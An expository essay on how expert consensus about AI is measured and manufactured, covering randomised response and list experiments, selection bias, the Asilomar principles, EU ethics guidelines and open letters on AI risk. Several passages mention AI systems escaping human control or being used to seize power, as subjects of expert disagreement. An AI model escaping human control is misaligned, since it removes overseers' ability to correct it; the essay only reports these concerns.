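Other methods protect respondents by preventing the researcher from knowing what any one of them thinks. In *randomised response*, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, each person responds to a statement picked at random. An expert might draw a card that says "I doubt that labs should commission audits" with probability *p*, and "I do not doubt that labs should commission audits" otherwise. She answers "true" or "false" without showing anyone the card.

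If a share π of the experts have doubts, the share λ who answer "true" is

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 35% answer "true", then π = (0.35 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.2, so 20% of the experts have doubts. Nobody can identify them, because a "true" could come from an expert who drew the other card. But the random draw makes the estimate less precise. With 51 experts, the 95% margin of error is about ±26 points, compared with ±11 if they all answered a direct question honestly. As *p* approaches 0.5, the protection strengthens and the margin grows without limit. At exactly 0.5, the answers contain no information about the experts' opinions.

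A *list experiment* needs no cards. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives one of them a list of harmless statements. The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents say only how many statements apply to them. With *m*₁ for the average count in the group with the longer list and *m*₀ for the other, the estimated share to whom the sensitive statement applies is

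π = *m*₁ − *m*₀

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey conducted after Kenya's 2007 election. One group counted how many of four ordinary campaign events they had experienced, such as seeing posters near their home. A second group's list added receiving money from a party or politician. The average counts were about 1.73 and 1.93, which suggests that around 20% had received money. A direct question gave a similar result. But when the added item was having voted for someone *because* of the money, the list experiment produced a clearly higher estimate than the direct question. Respondents seem to have been more willing to admit receiving money than to admit that it had influenced their vote.

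List experiments are useless for a small panel of experts. If 51 experts are divided into groups of 25 and 26, and the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is

√(1/25 + 1/26) = 0.28

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±55 percentage points. An estimate that 20% of experts doubt audits would have a confidence interval from −35% to 75%. The formula from Blair and colleagues gives a margin of ±51 points when applied to the average variation in past list experiments. Having respondents answer two lists, with each group receiving the sensitive statement in a different one, only reduces the margin from ±55 to about ±39 points.

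A list experiment would need about 6,100 experts for a margin of ±5 points. The NLP survey had 327 respondents from an eligible population of 6,323. Even with large samples, a direct question is often better, because a slightly biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased but very noisy one. According to the *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is preferable only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.6 points. List experiments also don't help with self-deception, since respondents still know their own answer to the sensitive statement.

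### How much pressure could add to 98%

Blair and colleagues compared direct questions with list experiments from three decades of research and found that the bias in direct answers was typically below 10 points. They found almost no bias in questions about prejudice, but direct questions overstated support for authoritarian regimes by an average of 14.2 points in the corrected figures. An expert who criticises audits in an anonymous survey has much less to fear than a critic of such a regime, who may fear prison.

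The bias also depends on how many experts don't truly support audits. If a share *s* of experts truly support them, and a share *f* of the others falsely claim to, recorded support is *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*. The table shows the level of true support that would lead the survey to record 98%.

| Share of non-supporters who claim support | True support |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97% |
| 50% | 96% |
| 70% | 93% |
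| 90% | 80% |

Research on other subjects suggests which rows are realistic. In a national survey after the 1952 American election, 74% of respondents said they had voted, although official turnout was 63%. If false claims account for the whole difference, about 30% of non-voters claimed to have voted. Studies of people with clinically confirmed drug use, which is illegal as well as embarrassing, find that between 30% and 70% underreport it. Even if 70% of the experts who don't support audits said they did, 93% of all experts would truly support them.

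Experts also seem willing to give unpopular answers in surveys. In the NLP survey, 67% agreed that most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, and only 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems. Among respondents who worked in industry, 58% said private firms had too much influence over the field. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the low support for notifying other labs also suggests this willingness.

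Dissenting under one's own name is harder, though experts do it. Javdani and Chang cite the economist David Card, whose research reached the unwelcome conclusion that raising the minimum wage had little effect on employment. Card later said he left the subject partly because the work "cost me a lot of friends". His case shows that pressure can silence experts even after they have dissented publicly.

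Pressure from employers can increase or reduce stated support for AI principles. Staff at a company that has promised audits may endorse them out of loyalty, while staff at a company that opposes regulation may hide their support for a government register of training runs. Such pressure could explain why company employees in the survey by Schuett and colleagues were less supportive than academics of proposals involving governments, but the employees could also have sincere opinions formed by working at a company.

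All these estimates assume that each respondent has a definite private opinion that differs from the recorded one. An expert who has never decided what "audit" means has no such opinion. The estimates also don't cover experts who have deceived themselves or who sincerely defer to specialists, and none of the methods described here would measure how many such experts there are.

Deliberate concealment therefore probably accounts for one or two points of a 98% endorsement rate in an anonymous survey, and perhaps five if experts are as secretive about their doubts as drug users are about drugs. For it to account for ten points, 12% of experts would have to lack real support for audits, and five out of six of them would have to claim it. In a show of hands, a unanimous vote could hide any number of doubters if everyone is waiting for someone else to object.

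## How drafting produces wording that everyone can accept

Unlike survey respondents, people who write a document together can change a statement until nobody objects to it, so the agreement they report comes partly from their editing.

Drafters can soften a disputed clause by changing "must" to "should", split it and keep the part that everyone accepts, or drop it. Each option makes the text easier to endorse without changing anyone's mind.

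Suppose 100 people are drafting a clause on how long outsiders should test a model before its release, and the longest test each would accept varies evenly from zero to ten weeks. If the clause needs a simple majority, they can adopt five weeks. If it needs 90%, they can't go beyond one week, because more than ten people would reject anything longer. The published clause would then reflect the limits of the most reluctant members, although half the group would have accepted five weeks. The drafters could also write "adequate testing" and satisfy nearly everyone, though each person might have a different number of weeks in mind.

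The philosopher Haixin Dang (2023) argues in *Minority Reports* that consensus building often ends in a "lowest common denominator". Her example is the IPCC's fourth assessment of climate science. The scientists could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels, so they left the data out, which lowered the projected rise much as choosing a low figure would have. Later observations showed a rise well above the projection.

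### The Asilomar AI Principles

The best-known AI principles to come out of such a process are from the 2017 conference at Asilomar in California. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the conference and described it in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). The aim was to identify the field's shared vision of AI, "should it exist".

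The organisers first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it, and condensed the list into principles by looking for overlaps. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees and revised the principles heavily in response. At the conference, small groups discussed the new list. Their comments led to additional principles, improved wording and, in several cases, competing versions of one principle. The organisers then asked all participants how far they supported each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

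*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a Slate Star Codex post by a blogger who took part in the discussions, calls most of the principles "generic platitudes", such as that everyone should benefit from AI. At the blogger's table, a philosophy professor explained the moral ideas behind each proposal and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously correct answer. At other tables, the blogger heard, people "did everything short of come to blows". A reader of the 23 principles can't tell which ones caused these arguments.

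The 90% rule guarantees that a published list will look nearly unanimous. Suppose participants vote on 50 statements, and support ranges evenly from 50% to 100%. Average support is 75%, but the ten or so statements that reach 90% average about 95%. If support in a far more divided group ranged evenly from zero to 100%, only about five statements would pass, but they would also average about 95%. To tell the two groups apart, a reader would need to know how many statements failed and by how much, and the institute's account gives neither figure.

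People who sign the list put their names to all 23 principles, but 90% support for each principle doesn't mean that 90% of participants accept them all. That would be true if the same tenth of participants objected to everything. If objections to different principles were independent, only about 9% (0.9²³) would accept the whole list. It's even possible that nobody would, because 10% opposition to each of the 23 principles is enough for every participant to object to two.

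### What the signatories said

The institute interviewed some of the signatories, and their answers show how much doubt a person can have and still sign. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, described feeling "a little bit torn" about signing. Weld disliked the wording of many principles and thought the list didn't reflect that some were far more important than others. But the spirit of the list seemed right to Weld, who also thought it was important to move forward.

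Under one of the principles, Capability Caution, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" because there is no consensus. Weld agreed, because a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But Weld was bothered that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman general intelligence might arrive very soon and that people needed to worry about it. Weld was much more worried about job losses and about terrorists using AI.

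Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He argued that AI safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI "will become maximally capable", because no harm would follow if they were wrong.

*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) collected further reasons for accepting the principle. Stefano Ermon of Stanford thought predictions are so hard that it is better to play it safe. Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be", since they might deprive people of some of the benefits. Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, saw no upper limit to what AI could do in partnership with humans. Banavar seems to have shifted the meaning of "limits" from facts about what AI can achieve to restrictions on building it. An expert who wanted to restrict AI because it might become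 very capable could accept the principle but reject Banavar's reason for it.

Conn summed up the principle as saying that it is safer to assume there are no upper limits. That goes further than the text, which only advises against strong assumptions. In *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal awkwardness*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg points out that the wording "goes both ways". It also applies to the assumption that the limits are very high, so nobody should rely on a brilliant AI to keep another AI in check. Sandberg still thinks safety researchers should plan for very capable systems, because overestimating AI does less damage than underestimating it.

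The signatories agree that nobody knows how capable AI will become, but they would probably disagree about how to divide a research budget between superhuman AI and unemployment. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes a distinction by the philosopher Steve Fuller that fits their case. In an essential consensus, a group reaches a decision by shared standards of evidence and relevance. In an accidental consensus, individuals arrive at the same belief for their own reasons, and rewording the question can change how many of them agree. Fuller counts only essential consensus as genuine. Miller is less strict, and thinks researchers who share methods and standards of evidence can have a consensus despite deeper differences. The signatories probably did not meet even that condition, since Weld and Yampolskiy disagreed about which evidence mattered.

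Another principle calls for efforts to reduce AI's risks "commensurate with their expected impact". In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Weld asked, "How could I disagree?" but was again uneasy about the premise that AI might well threaten humanity's existence. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin agreed in general but worried about the word "commensurate", which might refer to a risk's probability, the damage it could do, or the two multiplied together.

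Lin's example was a catastrophe that would affect everyone but has a probability of only 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If it would kill all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 80 lives, which would justify a rather small effort. If it would also prevent the births of 10,000 trillion future people, counting them as losses raises the figure to about 100 million lives, enough to outweigh most present problems. Two signatories could accept the principle, the probability and the multiplication, and still disagree completely about how much effort to make because only one of them counts future people.

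The institute chose the interviewees and published their answers on its own website, so the answers may not be typical. But this probably makes the reservations more significant, because an organiser has little reason to seek out signatories with doubts.

### Criticism and defence of the process

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object mainly to who controlled the agenda. The conference was invitation-only, and in their view it promoted longtermism (the belief that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority), kept the public out and strengthened industry's hold on regulation. They also find the principles vague. One gives people rights over the data they generate but doesn't mention data that others collect about them, and none defines what counts as a benefit or for whom.

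They trace the method to an earlier Asilomar conference, in 1975, where about 140 participants, most of them molecular biologists, agreed on how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, who organised it, attributed its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could deal with. Limiting the agenda is another way to produce agreement, since participants who discuss only laboratory safety can't divide over who should own the results. When many of the same organisers met again 25 years later, participants thought the model was no longer suitable, partly because opinion on biotechnology had become too polarised for consensus.

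Blue and Hogan also describe how the institute later used the principles in its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The letter cited the "widely-endorsed" principles, in particular one about planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". Weld and Lin could have endorsed that principle without wanting any pause.

There is still a good case for the process. The institute said it was looking for common ground and published the threshold, so readers can tell that the list isn't a random sample of opinions. Participants could amend a bad sentence, which survey respondents can't do. Discussion can also produce substantive agreement, as it may have done at the philosophy professor's table. Lin signed because the institute had consolidated several earlier sets of principles instead of adding another, and expected the principles to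 need further work. Like the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the list is a fair guide to topics worth pursuing, but it doesn't show that 90% of participants agreed on what to do about any of them.

### Geneticists and the acceptable dose of radiation

A group can also have reasons to hide disagreement from outsiders. Beatty (2006), in *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, studied a committee of scientists whose 1956 report had to recommend a maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The US National Academy of Sciences set up the committee after leading geneticists and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons programme, made conflicting public statements about fallout.

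Its members agreed that any radiation reaching the reproductive organs causes some mutations, that nearly all detectable mutations are harmful, and that the harm is proportional to the total dose. They were much less sure how large the harm was. One measure was the "doubling dose", the amount of radiation that would cause as many mutations as occur naturally. Estimates ranged from 5 to 150 roentgens (a unit of exposure), though several geneticists favoured 30 to 80.

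The committee recommended that people receive on average no more than 10 roentgens from man-made sources by the age of 30. Radiation at that limit would add twice the natural number of mutations if the doubling dose was 5 roentgens, but about 7% of the natural number if it was 150. Members could therefore endorse the same limit while holding very different beliefs about how much that radiation would harm future generations.

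The geneticists also differed over how to measure harm. Some multiplied the number of mutations by an average amount of damage. Others thought an average was hard to define, because one mutation might kill an embryo unnoticed while another left a child severely disabled. They preferred to start from observable disabilities. The report described both methods and concluded that geneticists "traveling by different routes" had arrived at the same place. Two members, Hermann Muller and James Neel, quarrelled that year over how to apply results from fruit flies to humans. According to *Performing Anger*, an essay on their dispute, a hastily arranged meeting did little to change either man's views.

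Beatty argues that concerns about credibility and authority affected how the committee weighed consensus against an accurate account of its disagreements. The Atomic Energy Commission could easily have dismissed geneticists who seemed unable to agree on the size of the danger. Miller draws the general lesson that experts may present a façade of consensus to protect their reputations and public trust in science. They have some reason for concern. Dang cites evidence that even modest scientific dissent reduces public support for environmental policy.

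Researchers disagree about whether the committee went further and concealed evidence. The toxicologist Edward Calabrese charges that members privately made very different estimates of how many children would suffer, feared that publishing them would undermine the recommendation, and suppressed some of the calculations. Beyea reviewed the record in *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science* and found that they suppressed none. Beyea also found that the evidence of the time strongly favoured proportional harm, and that Calabrese had misread some of the texts. The published report partly supports Beyea because it gave a thirtyfold range for the doubling dose, but that doesn't settle what happened to the separate estimates of affected children.

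The evidence is firmer for a popular version of the report, which the Academy sent to public libraries. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) quotes letters from 1960 in which four members wrote that the committee had never approved this version. Staff of *Scientific American* had written it, and the committee's chairman, a mathematician, had accepted it in a hurry. It described human mutations with observable effects as "universally harmful", while the committee's own text allowed that some mutations are harmful in some people and beneficial in others. Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes mutations, was sure the word "universally" had shocked the other members. The public therefore read a stronger consensus statement than the experts had agreed to.

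### The same numbers for two decades

An agreed text can also stay the same while its meaning changes. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. An American assessment in 1979 put it at 1.5 to 4.5 °C, and the IPCC repeated that range in 1990 and 1995, although climate models had changed greatly.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called the range an "anchoring device" in a 1998 article, *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy*. They argued that scientists kept the numbers fixed by adapting what they meant, and that people in different fields could use the same range in different senses without saying so. For example, one scientist might treat it as the spread of results from current models, and another as the limits within which the true value almost certainly lies. The stable range helped scientists and policymakers work together.

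A more innocent explanation is that new evidence had not yet justified a different range. The IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4 °C in 2021, when it had better evidence. But the two explanations could both be true, and if van der Sluijs and colleagues are right, people can agree on even a precise-looking number while interpreting it differently.

### Red lines in the European guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write ethics guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the two held workshops and drew up several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what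 they are.

According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that the chairman, a former Nokia executive, told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger recalled industry representatives saying, "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving". In slides for a European Parliament event in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The final guidelines, published the next month, instead discussed "concerns" and "tensions" between principles.

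Metzinger was a party to the dispute, but others support parts of this account. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group for technology companies, had made sure the term was removed. The mathematician Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't use, shared his disappointment but did not witness the meetings. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta and did not respond to EUobserver. Asked about the group's make-up, a Commission spokesperson praised its broad expertise and diverse views, which doesn't answer the complaint about the red lines. The companies may have had a respectable argument, for instance that an advisory group should not decide what to ban.

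Academics in the group, as well as industry, threatened to leave. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The group cut the section and added a footnote saying that some members considered such risks possible and many others thought them unrealistic. The guidelines therefore record the experts' disagreement about long-term risks but not their disagreement about red lines.

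When a document's authority depends on every member endorsing it, any member willing to leave has something close to a veto. The group had 52 members. If each independently had a 2% chance of leaving over a particular clause, the chance that at least one would leave is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65%. So a clause acceptable to 98% of such a group would probably not stay in the document if the group tried to keep everyone. Parliaments don't have this problem, because they can outvote a minority. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans several uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring.

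In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger wrote that he was not proud of the compromise guidelines but that they were the best in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta also found them unusually concrete in places. For example, the guidelines called for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before developing it.

### A declaration from Paris

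Governments draft under similar pressure. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. One of its priorities was to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

Every government can find something to support in the list, but the adjectives can conflict. "Open" might mean that anyone can download a model, that foreign companies can compete, or that poorer countries have access to the technology. On the first reading, openness can conflict with security, because a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The statement didn't rank the adjectives. It added that countries should take international frameworks into account, but didn't specify which ones or what to do if they differ. France could promote open models while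 China kept strict control of its domestic internet, and both could claim to be following the statement.

The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Vague wording thus lost the statement at least one signature, although it had probably helped to attract many of the others. Because the signatures represent governments' positions, they are not evidence of what AI experts believe.

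### Texts that leave the disagreement in

Drafters can also report a dispute instead of writing around it. The *International AI Safety Report* is a review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks by about a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, published in January 2025, describes three positions among experts on the possibility that humanity might lose control of AI. Some consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second edition, published in February 2026, again describes wide disagreement on the question.

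The report can do this partly because it doesn't recommend policies, so its contributors don't have to agree on one course of action. It also doesn't count how many experts hold each position, so readers learn that experts disagree but not whether a given position is held by a small minority or half the field.

Dang proposes that scientific groups without a consensus publish a minority report beside the majority's, as judges of the US Supreme Court publish dissents. Members could then stay in the group without endorsing claims they reject, so a threat to leave would have less influence. Critics worry that this would give fringe opinions a platform. Dang replies that it shouldn't, as long as members respond to evidence, and that a written dissent makes it easier to judge whether an objection is reasonable. Few people would probably use the option. The US National Institutes of Health allowed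 minority statements in a programme that issued more than 160 consensus reports on medical questions between 1977 and 2013, but only three reports included one. The panels may have agreed nearly every time, or dissenters may have found it easier to give way.

Organisers can also avoid overstating agreement by publishing a text under their own names. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Two months later, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) set out seven principles. The conference secretariat adopted them "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants and described them as open to refinement. A careless reader might still attribute them to all the participants. The text reports no objections, so it hides disagreement as thoroughly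 as the 2017 list does, but it doesn't claim that everyone agreed.

The 2026 text is more definite than the 2017 list on some points. Weld had complained that the 2017 list set no priorities, and the 2026 text makes human survival the first priority in these fields. Under the 2017 principle on human control, humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", so a government that chose to let an AI system launch nuclear weapons would arguably comply. The 2026 principles forbid AI systems to initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and require that people be able to override the systems even under severe time pressure.

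Other parts of the 2026 text are as vague as anything from 2017, such as the requirements that monitoring with AI be "responsible and ethical" and that governance be "globally inclusive". The 2026 text's narrower subject may also explain some of its precision elsewhere, since it is easier to write a definite rule about launching nuclear weapons than about AI in general.

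## Who is asked, who signs, and for what reasons

Critics of a drafting committee can at least check its membership list. An open letter names only the people who signed, and nobody knows how many read it and declined. A list of 1,000 signatures would look the same whether half of 2,000 experts signed or 1% of 100,000 did.

The number of signatures also grows as more people hear of the text. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, led a public statement against the AI company Anthropic. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November. Five days later *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the centre's newsletter, put the number above 1,000. Experts' opinion of Anthropic had probably not changed much in those five days, but the news had spread, and anyone could submit a name through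 a form on the statement's website.

Readers can tell who refused to sign a statement only when the group is small enough to list. Few companies build the most advanced models, so Axios could report in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that Anthropic was the only one that declined to sign an open letter led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nobody can make a similar list for AI experts as a whole, because no register of them exists and people disagree about who counts as one. Even people known to have refused may agree with a statement, since some fear their employer's reaction or dislike open letters.

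### Who gets an invitation and who replies

A survey does have a denominator, but its organisers decide whom to include. Schuett and colleagues, for example, said they had probably favoured experts they knew. People who care about a subject are also more likely to answer questions about it. Both effects follow the same formula:

observed odds = true odds × (supporters' chance of inclusion / opponents' chance of inclusion)

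The odds are the share of people who support a statement divided by the share who don't. People are included if they are invited and reply. If organisers are twice as likely to invite supporters as non-supporters, and invited supporters are twice as likely to reply, then supporters are four times as likely to be included, so the ratio is 4.

| True support | Observed if the ratio is 2 | Observed if it is 4 | Observed if it is 12 |
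|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

A ratio of 4 would raise support from about 92% to 98%, at least as large an increase as deliberate concealment is likely to produce in an anonymous survey. Raising support from 80% to 98% would take a ratio of 12. Differences in reply rates alone are unlikely to produce a ratio that large, but recruiting mostly from one movement might.

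Estimates of the danger from AI vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk, which covers human extinction and comparable catastrophes, asked attendees how likely extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. The median answer was 25%. The summit's question set a deadline and covered causes other than AI, and it came after more than two years of rapid progress in AI. These differences may explain some of the gap, but selection probably does too, since people who think the danger is tiny seldom become leaders in preventing it.

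The organisers of the summit published the answers of the 59 respondents who consented, and described the attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. On resources, respondents agreed most that the field should do more about people using AI to seize power, which 43 of the 59 (73%) supported. A critic replied that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain set of ideas, recommended essays by prominent members of that circle, and then presented the answers as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. If we take that guess literally and suppose that 40% of everyone else wanted to do more about such seizures of power, support in the whole field would be about 50%.

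The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for certain views. But they replied that attendees had voted on which essays to feature, and they thought many had answered the survey before reading the essays. They also said the respondents disagreed widely. These points answer the complaint about the essays better than the one about the invitations. Another critic proposed checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the majority view from each school of thought. This would be useful for other surveys too, because it doesn't require a list of the whole field.

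### Why people signed the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Within two months the letter had more than 50,000 signatures. The institute had personally approached leading researchers weeks before publication, and hundreds of them signed.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote to the first hundred whose email addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where both were students. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke to 21 signatories.

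Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step, although some liked the idea. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner called it "a particularly wise decision". The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

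The signatories signed the letter mainly to get somebody's attention. Reiner thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, since a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. Alan Winfield wanted regulators to act and expected the signatures to achieve nothing by themselves. Others wanted to alert the public.

The institute's main concern was that people might lose control of AI, but most of the signatories who contributed did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" described in parts of the letter. Their fears included misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, criminals using AI, job losses, the concentration of power and damage to the environment. Some of these have little to do with a pause in training larger models. For instance, a government could reduce criminal use by restricting access to existing models, which a six-month pause would not affect.

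Still, every signatory Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought unrestrained speed was the wrong way to develop AI. The letter therefore recorded real agreement about the direction of change, but that agreement was weaker than the letter's demand.

Only about a quarter of the emails produced a contribution, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves, so the 37 are a poor basis for estimating how many of the 50,000 wanted a pause. But they show that someone could sign the letter and still reject its central request. Struckman and Kupiec also note that their sample leaves out people who shared the letter's caution but didn't sign because they disagreed with its solution. Some of them may have held the same opinions as Baeza-Yates, who signed.

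### Twenty-two words about extinction

Two months later, CAIS published a one-sentence, 22-word statement calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not mention a pause. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

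A short text gives people fewer reasons to refuse. The sentence left out how likely extinction was, how it might happen, who should prevent it and what they should give up to do so. An executive who thinks a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does could sign, and so could a campaigner who thinks no company should build it.

Some signatories soon disagreed about legislation. In 2024, Hinton and Bengio supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman had signed the statement, opposed the bill. Both positions are consistent with the 22-word statement.

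Because the statement is short, pollsters could put its exact wording to other groups. Kestin and Soares collected the results and added their own results from a public event at Harvard University in March 2026.

| Group | Number | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| US voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70% |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | about 40% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before it began | 89 | 93% |
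| The same audience afterwards | 89 | 96% |

Unlike the list of signatures, these polls include the number of people asked, and support ranges from a minority to near-unanimity. Selection may not explain the whole range, because AI advanced a great deal between the polls. But it probably explains most of the high figure from the audience. Its members had chosen to attend a talk by Nate Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys.

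The Kestin and Soares study also shows how little we can infer about a person's other beliefs from their agreement with the statement. The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the statement, but only 57% put the probability at 40% or more. At least 36% of the audience therefore endorsed the statement but put the probability below 40%. These views are consistent, because even a 5% chance of extinction might be reason enough to make reducing the risk a global priority.

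During the event, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The number of people who agreed with the statement rose only from 83 to 85, partly because few were left to persuade. But none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show much, but a talk that persuades newcomers may not persuade specialists.

### A prohibition with two conditions

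In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the development would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

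This statement is more specific than the extinction statement because it says what should happen to superintelligence, but its two conditions leave the length of the prohibition open. An expert who believes that nobody can ever control a superintelligence could sign expecting a permanent ban, while one who expects researchers to solve the problem within five years could sign expecting a short delay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

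Somebody would also have to decide what share of scientists counts as a consensus. At 50%, the prohibition could end while nearly half of them still thought superintelligence unsafe, and at 90%, a small minority could prolong it. The choice of scientists could matter as much. People like the summit's attendees would probably be harder to reassure than the researchers in the 2023 survey, whose median estimate of the danger was a fifth as high.

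"Strong public buy-in" is no easier to measure. It might mean a majority in an opinion poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, and the statement doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree. The 70% of US voters who endorsed the extinction statement had not said what would persuade them to accept superintelligence.

### Safety researchers and accelerationists

Anthropic's chief executive signed CAIS's 2023 statement. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe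 AI company".

The signatories included Soares, Thomas Metzinger, Roman Yampolskiy, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement of accelerationists, people who want to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all recognised the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is for the greater good (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*). CAIS's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), also advertised a "rare coalition".

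The statement's website lists the signatories' names and positions but not their reasons. One reason appears in the headline of Combs (2026), *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. An accelerationist is unlikely to have signed for that reason, but could object to a company using warnings about danger to gain power over its rivals.

These differences would matter if Anthropic tried to satisfy its critics. It could stop developing more powerful models, which would please people who want a pause but not those who want faster progress. It could also publish its models for anyone to download, which might reassure people who fear one company's dominance but would alarm those who fear the models are dangerous. The signatories also don't have to agree on whether Anthropic is worse than its competitors. The website's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are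 also racing to build superintelligence, and singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company.

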